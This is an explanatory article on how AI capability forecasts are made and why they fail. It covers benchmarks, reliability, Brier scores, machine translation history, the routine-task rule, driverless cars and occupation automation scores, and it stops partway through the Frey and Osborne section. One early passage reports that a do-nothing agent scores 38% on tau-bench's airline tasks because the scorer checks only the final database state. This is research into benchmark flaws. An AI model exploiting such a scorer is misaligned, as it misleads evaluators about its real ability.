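# How organisations forecast which tasks AI systems will be able to perform, and why the forecasts go wrong

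## What a capability forecast is and how organisations make one

A capability forecast is a statement about which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to perform, and by when. Governments rely on such forecasts when they plan education and labour policy, hospitals when they decide how many specialists to train, and companies when they hire staff or buy software. Most of these forecasts are unlabelled assumptions in budgets or staffing plans, with no probability or date written down.

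A planner at a large retailer who writes "AI will never handle our customers' complaints" is mixing four questions: whether an AI system can settle a complaint in a test, whether it can do so reliably, whether it is cheap enough and legal to use, and whether customers and managers will use it. In customer service at the end of 2026, the answers to these questions differ a good deal.

### Four questions inside one claim

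Capability means what an AI system can do when tested on a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score systems. For example, τ-bench ("tau-bench") tests customer service. An AI agent, which is a language model that can take actions through software, chats with a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy, and looks up or changes records in a database. *CAST* (2026) describes the retail part as 115 tasks covering cancellations, returns, exchanges, address changes and requests for information, set in an invented shop with 50 products and 1,000 orders.

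That is close to the planner's question, but a score on such a test is weaker evidence than it looks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline part of τ-bench. Some airline tasks call for refusing a refund, which leaves the database unchanged. The scoring program mainly checks the final state of the database, so an agent that does nothing can pass these tasks. An agent could also do the right thing and fail, because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues left those tasks out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the accuracy of the systems they tested rose significantly.

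One group of researchers mainly studied reliability. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. They also reworded the instructions and deliberately made the software tools fail. Accuracy had risen quickly over those two years, but reliability had improved only a little overall, though somewhat more on the customer-service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The rule they broke most often was to charge or refund the correct amount.

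Two agents can both succeed on 90% of their attempts and still differ in ways that matter to the planner. If one fails at random, the chance that it handles the same complaint correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the other always fails on the same tenth of complaints, it handles the rest correctly every time, and the company can send the difficult tenth to its staff. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but still be unacceptable on its own.

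The price of running the model is a small obstacle by comparison. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work. At those prices, a long complaint in which the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 3,000 would cost 52 cents. The company using the model would also have to pay to connect it to its order system and cover any wrong refunds. Some suppliers have begun to take on part of that risk. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

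The law can require a business to keep human staff whatever its AI systems can do. From 1 January 2027, a California statute, AB 1609, requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let customers ask for a person during business hours. The business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day, according to the National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. A chatbot may still answer first. But a retailer of that size selling in California will need people available however good the chatbot becomes, so the planner's "never" could appear correct for years even if it is wrong about capability. The law also rests partly on a belief about what AI can do. Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026) argued for the bill by writing that automated systems often struggle with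 situations that need "judgment, flexibility, or empathy".

Adoption is the actual use of AI for a task at work, and it depends on all of the above and on trust. Executives told the consultancy Bain & Company that 32% of their AI projects in customer service get past the pilot stage, the second-highest rate of any business function, according to ITPro's *How viable is AI customer care?* Customers are less keen. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026) reports that the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, has received nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI since 2023, and that more than 90% were negative. People who post reviews often have a grievance, so that figure overstates the hostility.

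A poll of 1,001 American adults is more informative, although Parloa, which sells AI service agents, paid for it. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* that only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request, but 85% said they were likely to embrace a system that resolved their problem nine times out of ten. If those answers are sincere, much of the resistance is to systems that don't work, and it could fade fairly quickly once the systems work.

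The time between the arrival of a capability and its widespread use varies greatly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They add that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting a capability and the other its economic effect.

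### Tasks, occupations and jobs

Forecasts also go wrong when they confuse the tasks, occupations and jobs that AI will take over. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as deciding a refund. An occupation is a category of work that includes many tasks, such as customer service representative. A job is one post at one employer.

Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code. Now they type a prompt. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that case-handling time fell by 64%. AI has taken over most of a task there, but the occupation continues, with human advisers still part of the work.

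The effect on jobs in such a case is hard to predict from the technology alone. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15%, and by up to 30% among the less experienced. With 15% more output per hour, a company needs about 13% fewer hours to serve the same customers. It may cut jobs, answer customers faster, or take on more customers with the same staff, and no benchmark can determine which.

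Who benefits from AI also depends on how a company divides the work. In that study, the AI advised staff during the conversation, and novices gained the most. The review compares it with a sales experiment in which a chatbot did the opening work and passed the harder part to people. In that experiment, the more skilled agents reported more motivation and satisfaction, while the less skilled reported stress.

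Many companies had already divided customer service into separate tasks before the current AI systems arrived. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, used a rule-based chatbot to sort inquiries and pass on those it could not resolve to remote gig workers, who followed standard procedures and were paid per piece of work. Handling complaints there already consisted of several tasks, some of which had long been automated.

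### Five ways to make a forecast

The oldest method is expert judgement. An organisation asks a respected specialist or appoints a committee, and acts on the answer. This is quick, and a specialist can see difficulties that outsiders would miss. But an expert may understand the task and know little about AI systems, or the other way round. Experts also seldom attach a number to their advice, which makes it hard to check later.

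Economists who want to cover a whole labour market often start with a catalogue of the tasks people do in each occupation. They rate how far a given technology could do or speed up each task, then combine the ratings into an exposure score for the occupation. This puts hundreds of occupations on one scale, but errors in the ratings carry over into the scores, and the method assumes that an occupation is the sum of its listed tasks.

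In a survey, many experts answer the same question, which reveals how widely they disagree, and repeating the survey shows how their views change. The answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues cite this 69-year gap as evidence of how much a question's framing can affect the answers.

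In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely worded questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Over time this identifies superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. The method works well on well-defined questions about the near future. It is less reliable on distant ones, partly because participants wait decades to learn whether they were right. Questions precise enough to settle cleanly also tend to describe something narrower and easier to achieve than the broad idea planners had in mind.

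Trend extrapolation starts with data instead of opinion. The forecaster continues a measured series at its past rate of change. For instance, the research group METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI agent completes half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than tripled each year. Extrapolation fails when the rate of change shifts. Even when the trend holds, someone still has to judge how relevant the measured quantity is to the task in question. A trend in software tasks, for example, is only limited evidence of how well AI will handle angry customers.

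### Resolution and the Brier score

Checking a forecast requires resolution, which means settling the forecast question by a rule fixed in advance. The planner's sentence has no such rule, but a usable version might read: "By 31 December 2028, an AI system working alone will correctly settle at least 450 of 500 complaints drawn at random from our files, as judged under our policy by reviewers who do not know who did the work." This version is about capability, and the threshold of 450 sets the reliability required. Adoption would need a separate question, perhaps about the share of complaints that the company closed without staff in 2028.

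The date matters because it sets when a forecast can be judged. A never claim states that machines will not perform a given task at any time, or within any period that matters for planning. Without a date, it can be disproved if a machine performs the task, but it can never be confirmed, because a machine might still do so later.

Once a question resolves, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

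B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Suppose three planners assign probabilities of 0%, 10% and 25% to the complaints question, and the AI system then passes the test. Their scores are (0 − 1)² = 1.00, (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56.

| Probability stated | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
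|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A claim that something will never happen is a forecast of 0%, so it gets the worst possible score if the event happens. All three planners thought the event unlikely, but only one ruled it out. Forecasting 0% instead of 10% improves the score by 0.01 if the event does not happen and worsens it by 0.19 if it does, so it improves the average score only if the true chance is below 5%.

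The Brier score gives every question the same weight, however much depends on the answer. If a forecaster says there is no chance that AI will ever perform any of twenty tasks, and it later performs one, the forecaster's average score is 0.05. That looks excellent, even if a hospital based ten years of training places on the one wrong forecast.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasters can wrongly rule out a capability, or they can predict a change that does not happen. "AI will handle all our complaints by next summer" is a forecast of 100%, so it also scores 1.00 if it fails. Such overconfident forecasts may be right about capability but wrong about adoption or jobs. The historical cases, which run from machine translation in the 1960s to software and mathematics in 2026, include both errors.

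Checking an old forecast also requires a measure of what AI systems can do now. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025 and 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That same month, TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reported that more than 1,000 agents running on that model had written, tested and reviewed a working prototype of an operating system in eight days.

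Some organisations still claim that AI will never be able to do certain tasks. *AI in practice at hosting.com*, a web-hosting company's 2026 account of its own support desk, lists fixing customers' websites among the work that "will always require human intervention".

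## Machine translation: the US government's 1966 review

One of the earliest claims that computers would never be able to do a particular task was about translation. It came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who began working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951. A year later he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. By the end of 1958, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about $3 million a year.

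A machine translation group at Georgetown University claimed that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian was attainable in the near future. Bar-Hillel (1960) rejected the claim in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. He defined high quality as the standard of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. He wrote that he had an almost complete proof that machines could not reach that standard, "not only in the near future but altogether".

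### The box and the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), an appendix to that survey, bases its proof on a children's story. In the story, Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

If "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play, a translator whose language has a different word for each must choose between them. Every competent reader immediately chooses the playpen, and Bar-Hillel asked what they base that choice on.

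Grammar does not settle which meaning of "pen" is intended, because both are nouns that fit the sentence. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that enough of the surrounding words would settle an ambiguous word's meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for intelligent readers, who bring something to the text that a computer lacks. A program that translates "pen" as a writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

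The reader knows that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained that information. Macklovitch (1995) later pointed out that a machine would need both the facts about size and the ability to reason from them.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could supply the machine with this knowledge. He thought the idea "utterly chimerical", because it would require a universal encyclopedia. In a sense, people know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same.

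He conceded that such sentences might be rare in scientific writing, but if they appeared even occasionally, a person would have to check the output. He also thought his colleagues underestimated the remaining work. A program might cut the possible renderings of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80 (four words with three renderings each leave 3⁴ = 81), which makes the job look mostly done. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from earlier writers. He expected the last fifth to take many times the effort of the rest, with a few percent remaining out of reach.

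Bar-Hillel had himself seen a gap in this argument. Bar-Hillel (1953) had written that accurate automatic translation would need trillions of bits of storage, programs that improved by learning, or some combination of the two. He limited one verdict in the 1960 survey to machines that cannot learn, but in the appendix he ruled out any "existing or imaginable program". Bar-Hillel (1962) said that a radical change of approach might end the impasse, then called it quite certain that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

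### The committee and its evidence

The National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were paying for American research on machine translation and wanted their own advice on it. In October 1963 the foundation's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964, with John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chairman. Its other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. The linguist Charles Hockett resigned before the committee wrote its report.

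Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with machine translation. Oettinger (1963) had already broadly agreed in print with Bar-Hillel's critique. The committee heard from active researchers, but none served on it.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared the ways the US government could get Russian texts translated into English, including an Air Force system whose output human editors corrected. The report's evidence was mostly about money and time.

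| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine output, edited by people | $36 (Russian words) | 109 days on average, 44 if urgent |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) | not given |
| Outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) | usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words) | 50 pages in 15 days |

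The $36 figure left out overheads and the cost of the equipment, so the comparison made machine translation look cheaper than it was. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to freelance translators, was cheaper and faster.

The committee judged quality using a test in which people read the same Russian documents in different translations. Readers of unedited machine output in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing reduced those gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%. ALPAC also printed samples from an article on space biology. The Air Force system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric". Another system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". These ambiguities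 are of the kind Bar-Hillel described, but easier, because the surrounding text about biology would probably have resolved them.

In a small experiment on editing, the fastest translator slowed from 19.5 words a minute to 9.2 when correcting machine output instead of translating. One of the slowest sped up from 5.4 to 10.9. ALPAC concluded that editing would probably waste a skilled translator's abilities but could help a slow one.

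The committee's best argument was that even a good machine would have saved little money. The committee found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and over ten years it had put about $20 million into machine translation and related work. Hutchins puts American spending on machine translation research itself nearer $12–13 million, because the larger figure included computer equipment and other projects.

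ALPAC wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing. It considered a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not exclude one. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the MIT project and was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, though nobody could say when. The committee therefore did not claim that useful machine translation would never be achieved. It recommended support for linguistics as a science and for practical aids to human translators, and Pierce proposed $2.5–3 million a year for research on language with computers.

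### How much of the decline the report caused

US funding for machine translation had nearly disappeared within a decade of the report. Slocum (1985), in *A Survey of Machine Translation*, counts three government-funded American projects in 1973 and none by late 1975. The cuts had begun before the report, however. Nelson (1967), covering it for the journal *Science*, wrote that the sponsors had been losing confidence and cutting funds for four or five years. According to Hutchins, projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received nothing after 1963.

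The committee's own accounts show a less steady decline. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to just over $2 million in 1964, and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. Some work continued after the report came out in November 1966, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

The report probably did more to prevent a recovery than to start the decline. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards people kept quiet about an interest in machine translation, and that there was no substantial American funding for about twenty years. By contrast, King (1984) describes a large European Community programme, a national project in France and many funded projects in Japan. The state of the technology does not easily explain the difference, since the same technology was available to everyone.

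The sponsors also followed only part of the advice. Slocum notes that they did not provide the extra money for long-term research on language and computers. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, thought that the verdict on machine translation was not strictly justified but that the cuts were "timely", because existing programs had already done most of what the computing and linguistics of their day allowed. If so, the serious mistake was neglecting the research that might have produced a better method.

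Meanwhile, people kept using machine translation despite its poor quality when the alternative was to wait months or go without. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited translations, and Nelson reports that they were satisfied, mainly because the machine was quick. Oak Ridge seems to have kept its Georgetown system until at least 1979. The Air Force replaced its own system in 1970 with Systran, a descendant of the Georgetown work. Slocum estimates that computers translated about half a million pages in 1984.

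### Right for years, wrong about machines

The sceptics' short-term forecasts were more accurate than the enthusiasts'. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson in 1967 that "freely usable machine translation" would arrive within four to five years. By 1972, no system came close to matching a qualified translator. Macdonald could still have cited the satisfied readers at Oak Ridge, because there was no set test for whether a translation was "freely usable". According to Slocum, Bar-Hillel had softened his own position by 1971 and accepted that users had to decide what counted as high quality for each purpose.

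Bar-Hillel's "never" proved wrong in the longer term. A translation program in 1960 consisted of a dictionary and rules, and people had to write down all the knowledge it used. He was right that translating "pen" requires knowledge of the world and that nobody could write down all of that knowledge. But he concluded that no machine could have it, which follows only if writing it down is the only way to supply it. He mistook a limit of one method for a limit of all machines, an error that the economist Daniel Susskind later described in more general terms. Many readers drew a similarly broad conclusion from ALPAC's narrower forecast. Hutchins writes that the report convinced the public and much of the scientific community that machine translation had failed, or was very unlikely to be useful.

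The way past the limit began with statistics. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, and had a computer estimate from them how words and phrases correspond. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e that maximised

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is the probability of e as a piece of English, and the second is the probability of the French given that English. Nobody had to write rules of translation. In his survey, Bar-Hillel had warned against this reliance on frequencies, partly because it would produce smooth text whose errors readers could not spot. Statistical systems worked mostly with short phrases, so his example of the box and the pen remained difficult for them.

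Neural systems replaced statistical ones in the mid-2010s, and Google began switching its translation service in 2016. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the other words in the sentence, so "pen" can have a different representation beside a toy box than beside an inkstand. Developers train large language models to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, most of which has nothing to do with translation. To predict well, a model has to capture a good deal about which objects fit inside which others. This information is a rough substitute for the universal encyclopedia, and nobody has to write it by hand.

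Bar-Hillel's 1953 estimate looks good in this light. Seven years before he published the proof, he had named large storage and learning as conditions. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, meets both, since it takes up 1.6 trillion bits and learns its contents.

### Translation quality in 2025 and 2026

The field's main public test takes place at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The titles of its findings papers, as listed in the references of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), show the change. In the 2023 title, large language models were "not quite there yet". Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote in the title of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the era of these models had arrived but translation was "not solved yet". In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*,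 Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to easy test sets. They used harder texts and whole documents, and had professional annotators judge the results.

*WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) summarises that round, which covered 16 languages and up to 36 models. Google's Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose system, won most often. Dedicated translation engines, including Google Translate and DeepL, scored below the large language models on every task.

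Machine translation is hard to compare with human translation because the result depends on which qualities are judged and who judges them. In a 2020 paper cited by *Contrastive ESA* (2026), one team reported that its neural system translated news from English to Czech at a quality "comparable to human professionals". Judges found the machine better than a professional agency at preserving the meaning, but rated the human translations as more fluent. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings that crowd workers tend to favour literal machine translations and to mark down human ones that stray from the reference text, even though good translation often requires that freedom.

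For ordinary prose between widely written languages, the best systems now meet Bar-Hillel's standard of an average qualified translator. People probably keep their largest lead in languages with little text to learn from, and in literary work, where the voice matters as much as the meaning. Tests are moving in that direction, and WMT (2026) planned to examine formal and informal address, internet slang, and spellings stretched for emotion, with people judging every system. In 1966 machine translations were judged against human ones, but the reference translations in WMT's companion task on automatic scoring, where it supplies them at all, are machine output that people have edited or software has selected and reviewed.

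### The Lighthill report

Britain published a similar review in 1973, covering artificial intelligence as a whole. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, had commissioned it from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He blamed much of the field's disappointing record on combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must examine as a problem gets larger. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead ten moves, counting both sides, means considering roughly 35¹⁰, or nearly 3 million billion, sequences. Pruning hopeless lines greatly reduces the number, but it still grows exponentially.

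Lighthill concluded that programs could do well in narrow fields if programmers built in enough human knowledge, but he saw little hope for general programs. In chess, one of his examples, the best programs played like experienced amateurs after about 25 years of work, and masters beat them easily. He expected progress to depend on what human players could contribute.

The council then cut its support for AI at all but a few universities. Large-scale public funding returned only in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's investment in computing. As with ALPAC, the sponsor already had doubts before the report, so the report was not the only cause of the cuts.

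Faster computers did not eliminate the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, examined about 200 million positions a second and still relied on chess knowledge that people had supplied. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining far fewer positions.

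## Which occupations can be automated: the routine-task rule and the Oxford scores

Bar-Hillel had argued that machines could not translate well because nobody could write down everything a translator knows. Some forty years later, the same idea appeared in labour economics as a rule for the whole labour market, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The three economists wanted to explain why American industries that bought computers also came to rely on more educated workers, and their answer depended on which tasks a computer can do.

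### The routine-task rule

In their terms, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine, and so is much of bookkeeping. A task is nonroutine if people do not understand their own method well enough to put it into code. Drivers get through city traffic and doctors recognise illnesses without being able to list the steps. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of skill in 1966 with the remark "We can know more than we can tell", and economists call it tacit knowledge.

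The three economists predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine tasks that involve thinking or dealing with others. They expected little effect on nonroutine manual work.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and communicating | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace people | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing: computers help people |
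| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace people | Cleaning buildings, truck driving: little effect |

Their model puts this into one formula:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula adds C to L_R, computers are a perfect substitute for routine workers, and pay for routine work falls with the price of computing. Nonroutine labour is in a separate term that multiplies the first, so one more unit of it adds β × ((L_R + C)/L_N)^(1−β) to output. This amount grows as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. If β is one half, quadrupling L_R + C doubles the output added by an extra lawyer or manager. This gain depends on the assumption that computers cannot substitute for nonroutine labour, which is why C does not appear in the second term.

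To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined the US Department of Labor's ratings of what each occupation involves with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They set the average for each kind of task at 50 in 1960. By 1998, nonroutine analytic work had risen to 59 and nonroutine work with people to 62, while routine cognitive work had fallen to 44. The shift began in the 1970s and was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. They estimated that it could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates after 1970.

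The rule described those decades well. The authors were also careful about the future, writing that nonroutine cognitive tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation and mentioning neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, stated the constraint more strictly. He wrote that before a computer can accomplish a task, a programmer must "fully understand the sequence of steps" and then make the machine "precisely simulate" them. He considered the obstacles to automating work that needs judgement and common sense still immense.

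### The left turn against traffic

Levy and Murnane had chosen driving as their main example in a 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*. They considered a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who must judge where the cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman are and whether each is a hazard (quoted in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a blog post by a newspaper columnist who had shared their view). They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behaviour", a line that Frey and Osborne (2013) later quoted against them in *The Future of Employment*.

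In 2004 the evidence supported them. That March the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of desert, and the best entrant got about seven miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. Google announced in 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves on public roads, and by about 2014 its cars had covered more than half a million miles without causing an accident.

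Engineers fitted the cars with lasers and cameras and trained software on recordings of traffic, although nobody had discovered the set of rules. They also made the problem easier. As Frey and Osborne pointed out, a car can carry a detailed map of the entire road network, so its software has less to compute while driving.

Google's cars still had a person ready to take over. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, estimated that a car left to itself could go about 50,000 miles on motorways, which are easier than other roads, before making a major mistake. For one driver, that would be several years of driving, but a fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 150 miles a day, would make three such mistakes daily.

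Companies took little account of this in their timetables. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, but in 2022 it helped close the company developing the technology. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. General Motors planned a robotaxi launch for 2019 and gave up on the business in 2024, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

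Google's self-driving car project, now a company called Waymo, began carrying the public with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. In February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas and opening in more. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025, most of them in China. Waymo estimates that, over 127 million miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The cars are still limited to mapped areas, and remote staff provide guidance when the software has low confidence in what to do. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and the company suspended service.

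Levy and Murnane's forecast about the capability was proved wrong after about sixteen years, and Brin's was at least three years too early. Levy and Murnane judged driving by the only method of programming they could picture, while the companies relied on demonstrations, which provide little evidence about the rare mistakes that determine whether a car can drive without a human. This was the 80% fallacy again, since the last few percent took most of the time.

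### Susskind's diagnosis

*Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (Susskind, 2018) lists tasks that economists using the routine-task rule had wrongly said computers could not readily take over, starting with driving and including legal writing and medical diagnosis. By 2018 most large law firms used software that drafted documents, and a system at Stanford could match dermatologists at telling from a photograph whether a skin mark was cancerous. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn wrote that taking orders and waiting at tables were hard to automate. Later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave naming a bird from a fleeting glimpse as an example of a task that was hard to automate, and an app that identified birds came out within months.

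The items on this list vary in quality. The driverless cars of 2005 could not have coped with a city, as Susskind concedes in a footnote. Judging photographs of skin is a small part of a doctor's diagnostic work. The tablets do not wait at tables, since customers type in their own orders and a person still brings the food. But they illustrate Susskind's main point well, because the restaurants automated order-taking without a machine that behaves like a waiter.

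In his view, the economists wrongly assumed that a machine must do a task the way a person does it. Our inability to explain our methods is a barrier only if the machine has to copy them. This criticism fits Autor's 2014 wording better than the original 2003 paper. In that paper, Autor and colleagues warned that it is a fallacy to think a computer must reproduce everything a human worker does, and pointed out that cash machines replaced bank tellers without making polite conversation. But they still assumed that a programmer had to supply the rules.

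A rival explanation keeps more of the old rule. Autor described machine learning as a way of inferring, from human examples, "the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". On this account, the nonroutine tasks always had rules, and computers can now infer them.

Susskind answers with the game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts had long taught was a bad move. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals changed how they play. DeepMind's researchers later found that the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in 10,000, so a machine that was only inferring the tacit rules of human players would have played something else.

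The rival explanation has some merit even here, because AlphaGo first studied 30 million positions from games between strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. But its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and after three days of playing itself it was better than the version that had beaten Lee. A later defeat also supports Susskind, because it showed that a leading Go program's weaknesses, like its strengths, were unlike those of human players. In 2023 an amateur beat the program convincingly, using tactics that a computer had helped to find. The program lost because it did not understand groups of stones as human players do.

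The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If machines can only extract our tacit rules, they need many recorded human examples, and their performance should level off near that of the best humans. If they can find rules of their own, neither limit applies, provided that they get feedback on whether an attempt has succeeded, such as the final score in Go.

Susskind proposed replacing "routine" with "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do the task by following some routine, whether or not people do it that way. This is more accurate but much less useful, because it gives no way to tell in advance which tasks qualify, whereas the old rule at least gave an answer for every occupation.

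### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, had already tried to give such an answer at Oxford in 2013. They accepted that the routine-task rule described the past but expected it to fail from then on. With enough data, they argued, computers could already do almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks". These were creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation (handling irregular objects in cramped or disorderly places). They thought the bottlenecks would last another decade or two.

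For two of the three, their reasons came close to the argument they had just rejected. The main obstacle to automating creativity, they wrote, was stating our creative values clearly enough to program them. Social skills depended on common-sense knowledge that people would have to supply but find hard to articulate. They still treated tacit knowledge as a barrier to automating the work of art directors, though no longer that of truck drivers.

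Frey and Osborne took their list of occupations from O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation's tasks and rates the abilities it needs. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if existing technology could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

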